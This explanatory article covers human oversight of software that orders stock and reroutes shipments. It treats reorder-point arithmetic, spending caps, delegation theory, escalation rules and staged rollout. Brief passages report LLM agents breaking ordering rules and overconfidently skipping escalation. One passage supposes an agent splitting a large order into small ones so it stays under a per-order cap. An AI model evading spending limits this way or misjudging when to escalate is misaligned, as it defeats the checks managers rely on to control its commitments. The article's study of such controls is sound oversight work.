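# Human oversight of automatic ordering and rerouting in supply chains

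## How software orders stock and reroutes shipments without sign-off

Human oversight of automatic ordering and rerouting means that people in a company limit, check and correct what software does with the company's stock and shipments. Replenishment means ordering or moving stock to replace what customers have bought or the company has used. Rerouting means changing the route, carrier or destination of a planned shipment. A retailer with thousands of products in hundreds of stores has far more replenishment decisions to make each night than its buyers could review, so many companies let software place orders within limits that managers set beforehand. Some now let software reroute shipments within similar limits, though researchers have measured this much less.

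### One order, from the till to the supplier

If a store sells about 20 units of a product a day, the software uses that sales record to forecast demand. The forecast can be very simple. Oracle's *Creating and Modifying Replenishment Requests* describes a process that uses only each item's average daily demand over a past period.

The software then works out the stock position, which is the units on hand plus the units on order, minus the units the store owes to customers. It compares this figure with the reorder point, the stock level that triggers a new order. The reorder point has to be high enough for stock to last through the lead time, which is the time between placing an order and receiving the goods.

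Suppose the lead time is four days and daily sales have a standard deviation of 6. Over four days the store expects to sell 4 × 20 = 80 units. Good and bad days partly cancel out, so if one day's sales do not depend on the last, the standard deviation over four days is 6 × √4 = 12 and not 24. Managers want a 95% chance of getting through the lead time without running out. If sales roughly follow a normal curve, that takes 1.645 standard deviations on top of the expected sales:

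reorder point = 80 + 1.645 × 12 ≈ 100 units

The extra 20 units are the safety stock. The 95% is the chance that the store gets through one cycle without running out. The share of demand that the store meets is a different measure, and it is much higher here because, with orders of 200 units, the store would expect to miss about a quarter of a unit per cycle.

On Monday evening the store has 63 units on hand and 60 on a truck, so its inventory position is 123 and the software doesn't order. On Tuesday the store sells 25 units, the position falls to 98, and the software prepares an order. If it had counted only the units on hand, it would have ordered on Monday and again every evening until the truck came.

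A separate setting determines how much to order. Microsoft's *Design Details*, a guide to the planning settings in its Business Central software, lists several policies, including ordering a fixed quantity and refilling up to a maximum. Oracle's process computes an economic order quantity, the order size that minimizes the combined cost of placing orders and holding stock. If that quantity is 200 units at €8 each, the order comes to €1,600.

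Ordering systems described as "automatic" differ in whether a person must approve an order, so the word alone doesn't tell a manager who signs what. Many systems first create a requisition, an internal request to buy, and then a purchase order, the document that goes to the supplier. Workday's *Automatically replenish inventory* describes software that creates the requisition when stock falls below the threshold, and that companies can configure to issue the purchase order automatically after approval. ServiceNow's *Purchase requisition auto-order* describes a feature that also starts from an approved requisition. IBM's *Reorder items process* describes a company-wide setting that determines whether the reorder process creates approved or unapproved documents. If the setting is "approved", nobody has to see the order.

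Anyone can delete a purchase order at no cost until it goes out. After that, whether it can be changed depends on the supplier. Some accept changes until the evening before dispatch, while others start buying material the day the order arrives. Once the goods are on a truck, the store has to take them or pay to send them back.

### One reroute, from the delay signal to the customer

A reroute starts with a disruption. In *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, Gieger and Metzger (2026) describe software that detects a disruption, decides what to do, acts and learns from the result. They claim that this loop once took days and can now take minutes, but they give no measurements, and Metzger is an executive at SAP, which sells business software. The details of the steps differ by carrier and country.

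A container of machine parts has arrived by sea and should travel on by rail to a customer who expects it on Friday. On Monday the rail operator reports that a landslide has closed the line and that the train will run four days late. The software matches this report to the shipments on that train. It then searches for feasible alternatives, meaning those with free capacity, the right equipment and permission to carry the cargo, and puts a cost and an arrival date on each:

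| Option | Extra cost | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the train | €2,000 (€500 contract penalty for each late day) | Tuesday |
| Truck | €900 | Friday |
| Air freight | €6,000 | Wednesday |

The software cancels the rail slot, books the truck instead, sends customs new details if the change of vehicle or border crossing requires them, and confirms the delivery date to the customer.

The choice depends on the estimate that the delay will last four days. The truck costs €900 and waiting costs €500 a day, so the truck saves money only if the delay is longer than 1.8 days. If the operator clears the line by Tuesday, the company will have spent €900 to avoid a €500 penalty.

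An order for stock has one main point of commitment, when the supplier receives it. A reroute has several, involving different outside parties, and they can fall within minutes of each other. When software moves a shipment from rail to truck, comparing the options commits the company to nothing, but booking the truck does. The truck operator may charge for a cancellation, and another shipper may already have taken the rail slot. Notices of the change are hard to withdraw because other people act on them. A customer who has called in a crew for Friday, for example, has already spent the money. After the truck leaves, the only remedy is another reroute.

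### Fixed rules, trained models and LLM agents

Quite different kinds of software can carry out these steps, and they go wrong in different ways.

The reorder-point formula is a fixed rule, so the same inputs always give the same order. Its errors come mostly from wrong inputs, and they repeat. If a supplier now takes six days to deliver and the record still shows four, every order goes out too late until someone corrects the record. Such a fault can last a long time, but a person who looks for it can trace it.

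Trained forecasting models estimate demand from patterns in past data. They tend to fail when the future doesn't resemble that data, as with a new product or a promotion that nobody entered in the system. Empty shelves can distort forecasts more subtly, because a week without stock appears in the sales record as a week without demand. Optimisation models search for the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of constraints, so errors or omissions in the list can produce a bad plan. In the rerouting example, the model would have treated waiting as free if nobody had entered the late penalty.

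An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. An LLM agent can place different orders when given the same inputs. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had such agents run a simulated supply chain 30 times with identical customer demand. The coefficient of variation of total cost (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was between 26% and 52% for the three models they compared. Two other models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. This inconsistency matters more for oversight than the percentages do, because a manager who has checked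 how a fixed rule handles an order knows it will handle the same order the same way tomorrow, but can't assume this of an LLM agent.

Companies can combine all three. For instance, an agent might get a forecast from a trained model, then check its order against a fixed rule before the order goes to the supplier.

### Guardrails

That last check is a guardrail: a limit set in advance on what the software may do without a person's approval. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, draw a distinction that helps here. Authority is which decisions an agent may make, and autonomy is how independently it makes them in practice. Software with authority to spend €5,000 that still asks a buyer about every order has plenty of the one and hardly any of the other. Guardrails fix the authority. They come in four main kinds:

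- Caps on quantity or spending hold back any order above a given size or value.
- Lists of permitted suppliers and carriers keep the software from booking a cheap haulier that nobody has vetted.
- Legal and physical constraints exclude plans that would break the law or could not work, such as sending chilled food in an unrefrigerated trailer.
- Limits on how fast plans may change keep the software from revising an order at every small movement in the data.

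Business Central has a "dampener period", a number of days within which the software does not propose to move an existing order, and a "dampener quantity", below which it does not propose to change an order's size. Microsoft's *Setup Best Practices Global Planning Setup* recommends one to five days for the period and 5 to 20% of an item's lot size for the quantity. For a lot of 200 units, that means a threshold of 10 to 40 units. Microsoft's *Setup Best Practices* recommends a short period if the supplier accepts last-minute changes and as long a period as possible if it needs firm plans. A short period keeps stock lower but produces more rescheduling. The setting therefore depends on how hard an order is to undo, which seems right.

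Guardrails also differ in what happens when the software reaches one. In ServiceNow's system, a requisition above the maximum value waits for a buyer to create the purchase order by hand. This is escalation, in which the software hands a decision to a named person or role. In a simulation by Long and colleagues, by contrast, each agent had a fixed budget, and any order that exceeded its remaining funds was reduced without notifying a person.

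Setting the level of a cap requires a separate calculation, which is part of the theory. A cap also does not help when the software fails to place an order because its records show stock that is not there.

### Three ways to involve a person

According to Trumpler and colleagues, people in replenishment and transport planning typically define the constraints and supervise execution. Supervision can take three forms, and the store's order for 200 units shows how much they differ.

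With approval of each decision, the software acts only after a person signs off. It might prepare an order on Tuesday evening that a buyer doesn't read until Wednesday morning or Thursday. This wait is in effect part of the lead time. If sign-off takes two days, the goods arrive six days after the trigger, and the store expects to sell 120 units in that time, with a standard deviation of about 14.7. A reorder point of 100 then gives the store roughly a 9% chance of avoiding a stockout, when managers had asked for 95%. To restore the 95%, they would have to raise the reorder point to about 144. Of the 44 extra units, 40 cover expected sales during the two-day wait and the rest are extra safety stock.

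With review by exception, the software carries out decisions within the limits and sends the rest to a person. If the cap is €2,000, the €1,600 order goes out on Tuesday evening without a buyer seeing it. If the forecast had jumped and the software had prepared an order for 300 units, the order would have been worth €2,400 and would have waited for review. This lets the buyer focus on unusual orders, but it also means that nobody reviews a wrong order under €2,000.

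With after-the-fact monitoring, people review decisions and results once the software has carried them out. Both the order for 200 units and the order for 300 would have gone to the supplier. On Friday a planner looks through the week's orders, sees the jump, and finds that a data error caused it. The planner can correct the data and may still be able to cancel the order if the supplier is slow. Otherwise the store has 100 units too many, which is tolerable for a product that keeps and sells but much less so for fresh fish.

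A company can combine forms of oversight, such as review by exception during the week and a check of the results on Friday, or move from one form to another. Gieger and Metzger recommend that people validate an agent's proposals at first and give it more autonomy as its record of good decisions grows. Companies have fewer options for overseeing reroutes, because an offer of truck capacity may lapse before anyone opens the message. Gieger and Metzger want companies to set thresholds and escalation paths before a disruption occurs, and to define them more precisely the faster their agents can act.

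### The Beer Game and the bullwhip effect

A store's orders are its supplier's demand, so a small error in the store can become a large one two companies up the supply chain. Researchers study this with the Beer Game, a simulated supply chain that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed in the early 1960s as a classroom exercise. Much of the later evidence on LLM agents comes from versions of this game.

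Sterman (1987) gives the rules of the game in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*. Four players each run one stage of a beer supply chain: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor or a factory. Every week, each player fills incoming orders and decides only how much to order from the stage above or, at the factory, how much to brew. Each stage starts with 12 cases of beer. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case owed to a customer costs $1.00, and the team tries to minimize the total across all four stages. Players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. Customers want four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from week 5 until the end.

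Versions of the beer distribution game differ, so costs from one are no guide to costs in another. *Computerized Beer Distribution Game Management Flight Simulators* (Li, 2000) gives the order delay as two weeks. Long and colleagues' version runs for 25 weeks, while Sterman's ran for about 36.

In Sterman's beer supply game, demand changes only once, rising from four cases to eight, and teams handle it badly. Sterman collected 48 games and kept the 11 with consistent handwritten records, which left 44 players, including students and executives. Their teams spent on average ten times as much as a simulated benchmark, which used a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings and no more information than the players had. Factory orders peaked at 32 cases on average. Stocks first collapsed into backlogs, then overshot when all the beer on order arrived.

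Sterman also worked out why. He found that a short formula accounted for most of the variation in what players ordered:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × goods on order)

Here α is the share of the gap a player tries to close in one week, and β is the share of the goods on order the player takes into account. Ideally, both would be 1. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players took account of more than two-thirds of what they had on order. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes because the first has not come yet. The stock position in the store's software counts every unit on the truck, so its β is 1 by design. LLM agents are not guaranteed to count all the goods on order, and Long and colleagues list neglecting them among the systematic errors of untrained models.

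The bullwhip effect is the growth of order swings from the customer up to the factory. The name comes from Procter & Gamble. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* reports that the company's executives noticed that babies used Pampers at a steady rate, while distributors' orders swung widely and the company's own orders for materials swung even more. Hewlett-Packard found the same pattern in its printers. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) explains that orders can have a higher variance than sales, so a supplier who plans from orders is using a distorted signal. The usual measure is the variance of one stage's orders divided by the variance of the orders it receives, and any value above 1 indicates a bullwhip effect. In Sterman's games, the variance of orders grew 5.5 times from retailer to factory.

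Careless players are only one cause. Long and colleagues, summarising Lee and his co-authors, name four drivers: how companies process demand signals, order batching, price fluctuations, and rationing, where buyers who expect a shortage ask for more than they need. The Beer Game leaves out most of these, since it has no price changes and no limit on factory capacity. Real supply chains have all four, and software that works correctly can produce at least two of them.

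The store shows both. It sells around 20 units a day but buys in batches of 200, so its supplier receives no orders for about nine days and then a large one. Suppose the store instead orders daily, topping its position up to 100, and the forecast rises from 20 units a day to 24. The target rises to 96 + 20 = 116. On the first day the store sells 24 units and orders 40, which is 24 to replace sales and 16 to reach the new target. A 20% rise in demand has doubled the order. MIT Sloan Management Review notes that long lead times make this worse. In this example, with a lead time of eight days, the same change in the forecast would add 32 units instead of 16.

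Rerouting may produce its own version of the bullwhip effect. Gieger and Metzger warn that companies with similar data and similar optimisation logic could all turn to the same suppliers or transport capacity at once, though they cite no case of this. If a hundred companies receive the landslide report in the same minute and each company's software picks the truck, its price will soon rise above €900.

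## Theory: where to set the limits and when to ask a person

Economists studied how much freedom to give a delegate long before software placed orders. Bengt Holmström set out the standard model in work from 1977 and 1984. In it, a head office delegates to a manager who knows more than it does but has slightly different goals. According to Kleiner's *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022), economists have used the model's main result to explain why managers face spending caps.

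### Why a cap can beat both freedom and approval

In a simplified example, a human buyer orders one product for a store. The right order depends on local conditions that the buyer can see and head office can't. As far as head office knows, any number from 0 to 400 units is equally likely to be right. The buyer earns a bonus for full shelves and so always wants 100 units more than the right order. We also assume that the harm from a mistake is proportional to the square of its size, so missing by 100 units is four times as bad as missing by 50.

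If the buyer orders freely, every order is 100 units too high. If head office ignores the buyer, the best it can do is order 200 units every time. Head office could also ask the buyer for a proposal and then decide for itself, which is how the model represents approval of each decision, or it could let the buyer order any amount up to a cap.

The best cap here is 300 units. When the right order is below 200, the buyer still orders 100 too many. When it is above 200, the cap limits the order to 300, which is the average of the right orders in that range. So small orders still respond to local conditions, and large orders are no longer too high on average.

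*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the formulas. If the right order lies between 0 and 1 and the buyer leans upward by b, the best cap is 1 − b and the expected loss under it is b² − (4/3)b³, as long as b is no more than a half. Deciding without the buyer costs 1/12. Converted back into units, the typical errors (root mean square) are:

| Buyer wants this much extra | Buyer orders freely | Best cap | Buyer proposes, head office decides | Head office decides alone |
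|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units | 40 | 37 (cap of 360) | 70 | 115 |
| 100 units | 100 | 82 (cap of 300) | 115 | 115 |
| 160 units | 160 | 109 (cap of 240) | 115 | 115 |

Head office does badly with proposals because it knows the buyer exaggerates, so it discounts them. If the buyer wants at least 100 extra units, head office can learn nothing useful from the proposals. A cap avoids this problem because head office commits in advance to accepting any order below it. The cap is only slightly better than full freedom when the buyer wants just a few extra units, and a buyer who wants 200 extra units should get no discretion.

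These results depend on several conditions. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) assumes that the agent is informed but biased, and that the principal cannot promise payments that depend on the decision. It shows that a continuous range of permitted choices is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough. The principal must also keep to the rule, though *Relational delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) finds that a simple upper limit is still best for small biases when the principal can only partly commit.

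The limit can also take other forms. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) shows that when only a few situations are possible, the best menu of permitted choices leaves out some middle options so that the agent can't compromise. *Random Cap* (2026) adds that if the agent's bias varies with the situation, a single upper limit may be too restrictive and the principal may need lower limits as well. Lower limits are easy to forget in ordering, but an order that is too small can leave the shelf empty.

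### When the problem is error

Ordering software earns no bonus, so it lacks that motive to pad orders. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), most present-day AI agents "arguably" have no hidden agenda, though they may still behave in undesirable ways. Long and colleagues value guardrails because they prevent expensive actions when an agent's reasoning or forecast fails. It is unclear how much of the theory still applies when nobody is padding the orders.

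Software that processes sales from every till each night uses more information than any reviewer could take in, and a company that overrules it freely loses some of the benefit of that information. But the buyer may know about things missing from the software's data, such as roadworks outside the store.

Software will also order too much every night, much as the buyer did, if someone has entered too high a cost for running out of stock. A company can't change a buyer's motives, but it can correct this setting, and it should do that rather than rely on a cap. LLM agents are harder to correct, because nobody can look up the setting that makes a language model order too much, and a company that rents the model may be unable to retrain it.

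A cap works as a filter against random errors. Suppose that among 10,000 orders, real surges in demand produce 20 orders above 400 units and data errors produce 30. Then 60% of the orders above 400 are wrong, even if only 1% of all orders are. If the company lowers the cap to 300, it might catch 40 wrong orders along with 400 right ones, so only 9% of the orders the reviewer sees will be wrong. The formula 1 − b doesn't help in choosing the cap, because the right level depends on how errors and real surges are distributed by size. A company can count both in its own records.

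Requiring managers to approve every decision also gives them less control than it seems to. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction by the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. A system that picks the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still sign off on the decisions. For example, a planner who approves one of three routes found by the software has not considered a fourth route that the software left out.

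*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that handing every decision to an agent requires near-perfect alignment if the agent faces the same problems as the person. If the agent can reach problems that the person can't, a capable but imperfect agent may be the better choice. Nightly ordering for thousands of products looks like such a case.

### A three-part rule for escalation

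A range of permitted decisions has an edge, and the software needs a rule for when it has reached one. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a compact version. The agent should escalate if any of these is true:

- its estimated chance of success is below a confidence threshold
- the action is irreversible
- the cost is above an autonomous budget.

The company has to supply both numbers and the list of irreversible actions. The list is hard to apply to automatic ordering because Roitman's examples of irreversible actions include making purchases, alongside sending emails and deleting files. Read literally, the rule sends every stock order to a person, which amounts to requiring approval of each decision, with the delays that causes.

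It makes more sense to treat irreversibility as a matter of degree, measured by the cost of undoing the order by the time somebody looks at it. Suppliers differ in how late they accept changes, so the same order can be cheap to undo with one and close to irreversible with another. The cost of undoing is then part of the loss from an error, and one calculation gives both of the missing numbers.

### What a review has to save

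Suppose the software prepares an order that may be wrong. A review saves money only if the order is wrong and the reviewer notices. It costs the reviewer's time, whatever the company loses by waiting, and the harm from correct orders that the reviewer wrongly changes. So a review pays when:

chance of error × chance the reviewer catches it × loss > review cost + delay cost + expected harm of wrong overrides

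Suppose 1% of orders are wrong, a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones, and a review costs €4. If the other two costs are zero, a review is worthwhile only if the loss from a wrong order exceeds €4 ÷ (0.01 × 0.6), or about €667.

The loss from a wrong order is usually much less than the order's value. Excess tinned soup sits on the shelf for longer, and the company might lose 20% of what it paid. In that case the order cap should be about €3,300. Excess fresh fish is thrown away, and if the company loses 80%, the cap should be about €830. A single cap of €2,000 for the whole store is too low for soup and too high for fish.

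Delay can easily cost more than the reviewer's time. Suppose the store in the earlier example, which sells 20 units a day, hasn't planned for a two-day wait for sign-off. It can expect to miss about 20 more sales than usual before the goods arrive. At a margin of €2 a unit, that costs roughly €41 and raises the minimum loss that justifies a review from €667 to about €7,500. The store can avoid most of this cost by ordering earlier to allow for the wait.

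Wrong overrides are more serious, because they can make review worthless at any order size. If a reviewer wrongly changes 2% of correct orders, and each wrong change costs as much as a missed error, then for every €100 at stake, review saves 60 cents (0.01 × 0.6 × €100) and causes €1.98 of harm (0.99 × 0.02 × €100). Raising the cap doesn't help, because both figures grow in proportion to the order. With these numbers, a reviewer who wrongly changes more than about 0.6% of correct orders does more harm than good, even before counting the €4. How often reviewers do this is a question for experiments.

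*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives much the same condition in a different way. In its model, an LLM agent about to finish a task should hand it to a more senior agent if its own chance of success is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior agent's chance of success, γ is the cost of asking and L is the loss from an error. If the senior agent is a human reviewer and a wrong override causes the same loss as a missed error, this is the review inequality rearranged. If the reviewer is no more likely to be right than the software, asking is not justified, however large the loss.

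Review therefore has to concentrate on orders that are likely to be wrong. Among orders with a 30% chance of error, the reviewer could wrongly change up to a quarter of the correct ones and still do some good. If review caused no wrong overrides or delay, it would be worth its €4 cost as long as a wrong order lost at least €22.

The calculation also shows that joining the conditions with "or" can pick the wrong orders for review. Suppose the confidence threshold is 95% and the limit on the loss at stake is €667. An order with a 96% chance of being right and €600 at stake passes both tests, although a review would save about €14. An order with a 99.9% chance of being right and €3,000 at stake is held for review, although a review would save less than €2. A rule that multiplies the chance of error by the loss at stake would send the first order to review and let the second through.

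The separate spending limit still earns its place, though, because it works even when the software's confidence is nonsense.

### When the software misjudges its own confidence

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the confidence threshold for the simplest case, in which asking a person always gives the right answer. The software should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost). If a review costs €4 and an error costs €400, the threshold is 99%.

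They also prove that any systematic bias in the software's confidence raises the expected cost, because it shifts the effective threshold. If the software overestimates its chances by five points, a 99% threshold is effectively 94%. An order with a true 95% chance of being right then goes out unreviewed, at an expected loss of €20, when a review would have cost €4. Costly errors call for high thresholds, which leave very little room for miscalibration.

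DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how well eight language models estimate their own accuracy. Each model made yes-or-no predictions on data from real human decisions, then chose whether to act or escalate. The researchers first told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and recorded how often they escalated at each level of accuracy. They then withheld this information and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its new escalation rate. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was as much as 38 points too low on some loan decisions and 27 points too high on some toxic comments.

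The demand-forecasting task was to predict whether a guest would keep or cancel a hotel booking, which is quite different from choosing an order quantity. The models are also older or smaller than the best current ones, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The GPT-5-mini result is still a useful warning, because a company that checks only average calibration could miss errors that cancel out across products.

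Instructions helped in part. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, and gave it more room to reason, its share of cost-optimal choices rose from 65% to 87%. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, made the right choice in all but one case after fine-tuning on worked examples, but its score fell to about 84% without the accuracy hint. It had learned to do the calculation but still needed to be given the accuracy figure. A company that keeps records of past errors by product and order size can supply that figure itself, and probably should, since the records don't depend on what the model reports.

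Another approach does not use probabilities. *LEASH* (2026) describes a weaker computer-use agent that hands a task to a stronger one when its uncertainty score exceeds a cut-off. The designers set the cut-off so that a chosen share of reference tasks would trigger a handover. The scores only need to rank tasks correctly, so uniform overconfidence does no harm. A retailer could set a cut-off from past orders in the same way and send the least certain 1% to a buyer. The drawback is that the retailer would base the 1% on how many orders the buyer has time to read, without considering what the reviews save.

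### Limits per order and limits on the total

So far we have considered each order separately. Suppose a chain has 500 stores, and the software may spend up to €5,000 per order without approval. A data error inflates the forecast for every store, and the software places an order of just under €5,000 for each one. None of the orders needs approval, but together they commit the company to almost €2.5 million.

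If each of 500 stores had a 1% chance of an error each night and the errors were independent, about five stores would go wrong on a typical night, and rarely more than a dozen. Wrong orders would total about €25,000 a night. If instead one shared error hit all 500 stores on 1% of nights, the average would be the same, but the company would have €2.5 million of wrong orders in one night, roughly every hundred days. A manager who looks only at the average error rate can't tell the two cases apart. Software makes shared errors more likely than human buyers did, because one forecast feeds every store.

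A limit on the total catches the bad batch. If the stores normally order €1,600 each, the usual total is €800,000, and a nightly limit of €1.2 million would hold the batch back. The software has to add up the orders before it releases any of them. Otherwise the first 240 stores get their inflated orders and the other 260 get nothing. Reviewing the total also takes little time, because a person only has to notice that one figure is three times its usual size, rather than check 500 orders.

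Delegation theory favours limits on totals for a different reason. *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) shows that when an agent has a constant bias over several decisions, a ceiling on their weighted average may be the best rule. Caps of this general kind come close to the ideal when there are many independent decisions. They work because a buyer who wants 100 extra units in every store still agrees with head office about which stores need stock most. Kleiner shows that even when the bias is too large for separate caps to leave any discretion, the company can fix the sum of two decisions and let the agent split it. With a smaller bias, the best rule is more complicated than a cap on the sum.

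A shared forecast error breaks the independence assumption, so the case for totals in ordering rests mostly on the €2.5 million night. Frankel's and Kleiner's results add a reason to set generous caps for individual stores once a total is in place. A total can't replace those caps, because an error that swaps two stores' orders leaves the total unchanged. When the total is tight, a large order for one product also leaves less for the others. *Delegating Resource Allocation* (Galperti, 2015) studies floors and caps for each category when overall resources are finite. A floor for milk, for instance, would keep a big promotion from using up the night's budget.

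Limits also have to apply to total spending over time. Software that tops up stock daily can spend €1,200 on Monday and €1,200 on Tuesday without reaching a €2,000 per-order cap, and an LLM agent might split one large order into two small ones. A weekly limit per product or supplier covers both cases.

Errors can also feed on each other, as they do in the bullwhip effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm from an unreviewed action grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews. If a is that share, the average cost per action is:

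(1 − a) × review cost + a × harm × (1 + βa)

Here β measures how strongly errors spread. With a €4 review, €2 of expected harm from a single unreviewed action and β = 1.5, the cost is lowest when a is one third. The company would then review two-thirds of its orders, even though each review costs twice the expected harm from one order by itself. That seems too pessimistic for stock orders, because the formula treats all actions as equally risky and β is an assumed value. But it is plausible that where errors spread, review is worth more than a calculation for one order suggests.

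### Trimming an order or holding it

When an order exceeds the cap, the software can reduce it and send it, or hold it until a person decides. For example, the order for 300 units that followed a jump in the forecast exceeds a cap of €2,000, which buys 250. The software can order 250 units now or hold the order for two days, until a buyer reviews it. The result of either choice depends on whether demand has really risen.

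| Response | Store really needs 300 | Store needs 200, and the jump is a data error |
|---|---|---|
| Trim to 250 and tell nobody | 50 units arrive a day late | 50 units too many, and probably 50 more the next night |
| Hold the whole order | All 300 arrive two days late | The right 200 arrive two days late if the buyer spots the error, otherwise 300 |
| Send 250 and hold the other 50 | 50 units arrive two days late | 50 units too many if the buyer spots the error, otherwise 100 |

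The "50 more the next night" arises when the software refills stock up to a target. A trimmed order leaves the stock position short of that target, so the software orders the rest the following evening. Trimming then delays an error without stopping it. It works better against brief panics, where a day's delay is enough for the cause to pass. Long and colleagues describe their agents' budget limit as a brake on this kind of panic buying after a stockout.

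Holding the whole order stops the error if the reviewer is good, but it also puts the undisputed part at risk. That is a bad choice when the store is running low, because it would need the first 200 units under either forecast. Sending the undisputed part and holding the rest usually looks best for goods that a supplier will ship in two lots, but it fails where there is a minimum order or a high delivery charge. Whatever the software does with the order, it should notify someone, because trimming an order without telling anyone hides the fault that caused the problem.

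### Fixed caps and real surges

The surge may well be real. Kleiner points out that the best cap on a single decision is so tight that both the principal and the agent would prefer a larger action when the need is great. The principal accepts this because a looser cap would encourage padding on ordinary days. With software, this reason for a tight cap is weaker, and the loss it causes is easy to calculate.

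If a heatwave doubles sales of a drink from 20 units a day to 40, software that orders ten days' worth at a time will prepare an order for 400 units, worth €3,200. A fixed cap of €2,000 would hold that order until a person approves it. If the store has 98 units on hand or on the way and a four-day lead time, it will run out even if the order leaves at once, and each day of waiting loses another 40 sales. At a margin of €2 per unit, a two-day hold loses €160 in one store and €80,000 across 500 stores.

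Two days is an optimistic estimate. The heatwave sends all 500 orders to the buyers on the same evening, so the queue is longest when waiting does the most damage. At five minutes each, the orders would take more than 40 hours to read.

A cap that follows demand avoids some of this. The company could allow orders of up to 1.5 times ten days' average sales, which is 300 units in a normal week. After three hot days, the seven-day average is 28.6 units a day, so the cap rises to 429 and the order for 400 goes through. With a 28-day average, the cap rises only to 332 and the order has to wait for approval. A shorter average lets orders for real surges through sooner, but it also raises the cap more after a one-day blip.

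The cap must also be based on different data from the order. If the company links it to the forecast, a forecast that is too high raises both the order and the cap, so the cap won't block the excessive order. Recorded sales are a better basis, unless the tills recorded each sale twice. In that case, the company needs another comparison, such as the number of customers or sales in nearby stores.

The cap in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* also moves with news about demand. In the paper's main example, the manager's bias grows with demand, so news of strong demand both shifts and narrows the permitted range. A strong enough report may leave the manager no discretion. Ordering software gives no such reason to narrow the range when demand surges, except possibly in a shortage where buyers, or agents that imitate them, pad their orders.

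### Applying the theory to rerouting

The delegation models above deal mainly with quantities such as spending, and the confidence experiments with yes-or-no answers, so they apply to routes only by analogy. The review calculation works well enough for routes. In the landslide example, the software books a €900 truck to avoid a €2,000 penalty. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the line will reopen after one day, which would cut the penalty to €500, so the truck would cost €400 more than waiting. If a planner who calls the rail operator would catch 60% of such cases, the call saves €48 on average (0.2 × 0.6 × €400).

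But the truck may go to someone else in the meantime. It is worth €800 to the company on average, because it saves €1,100 if the delay is long and wastes €400 if it is short. After the €4 review cost, the call is worth making only if the chance of losing the truck is below about 5.5%. The call could therefore be sensible in the morning, when trucks are plentiful, but a mistake an hour later. A limit in euros doesn't account for this change, so a rerouting rule also needs a deadline and a default for when nobody answers in time.

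Shared errors also affect rerouting. If 100 containers were on that train, one mistaken report would commit €90,000, even though each €900 truck is within its limit. Trimming is rarely possible, however, because a company can send 250 units out of 300 but usually can't put 80% of a container on a truck.

The software should remove routes that break legal or product-safety rules before it compares prices, whatever its confidence level. A carrier is either allowed to carry a class of dangerous goods or not, and sanctions law prohibits sending a shipment through a blocked party even if the detour is expensive. Chilled medicines must stay within their approved temperature range, whatever a refrigerated trailer costs. If a company writes such a rule into an optimisation model as a €10,000 penalty, the model will break the rule whenever doing so saves more than €10,000.

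The software should be just as strict when the facts are uncertain. If the carrier's dangerous-goods certificate is missing from the records, the software should treat the route as closed until somebody confirms the certificate. If no lawful route remains, it should escalate to the planner, who can't approve a forbidden route either but can look for options the software didn't have, such as a cold store near the port where the medicines can wait for the train.

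## Design guidance: review, escalation and stopping

The review calculation assumed that somebody reads what the software sends, catches a known share of the errors and answers in time. Managers have to start arranging all of this before they know how good the software is.

### Introducing the software in stages

A company can start by running the software alongside the old process. Each night the software prepares orders but does not send them, while the buyers order as before. This is an easy way to find crude faults. If somebody has entered a pack size wrongly, the software may propose 200 cases where the store needs 200 cans, and a buyer who compares the two lists will see the error at once.

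The comparison is weaker evidence that the software would keep the shelves full, because the buyers' orders still determine the stock. If a buyer orders too much on Monday, the software proposes little on Tuesday, and nobody learns how the software's own Monday order would have turned out. The disagreements are still worth studying, and once the sales are known, a buyer can judge pairs of orders that differed by more than, say, 20% without knowing which order came from the software. The trial should include a promotion and a holiday, because a quiet month doesn't test how the software handles unusual demand.

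Next, buyers approve each decision for one product group or a few dozen stores. If they change few orders, it can mean that the software is good or that they have stopped reading the orders. A manager can find out which by planting errors in the queue and blocking them from reaching a supplier. If the buyers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is about 60%, the same figure as in the review calculation. With only 20 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

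After that, the software can place orders within its limits, starting with low caps and with products that keep. Gieger and Metzger's advice to extend autonomy as an agent's record improves leaves open what counts as a good enough record. The company should settle this beforehand, along with what would make it go back a stage. The criteria could look like this:

| Stage | Evidence for moving up | Reasons for moving back |
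|---|---|---|
| Running alongside | Four weeks without an unexplained order above the cap, and buyers find the software's order at least as good in most disagreements | None, as no order goes out |
| Approval of each decision | Buyers catch most planted errors and find few real ones | A fault that nobody can explain |
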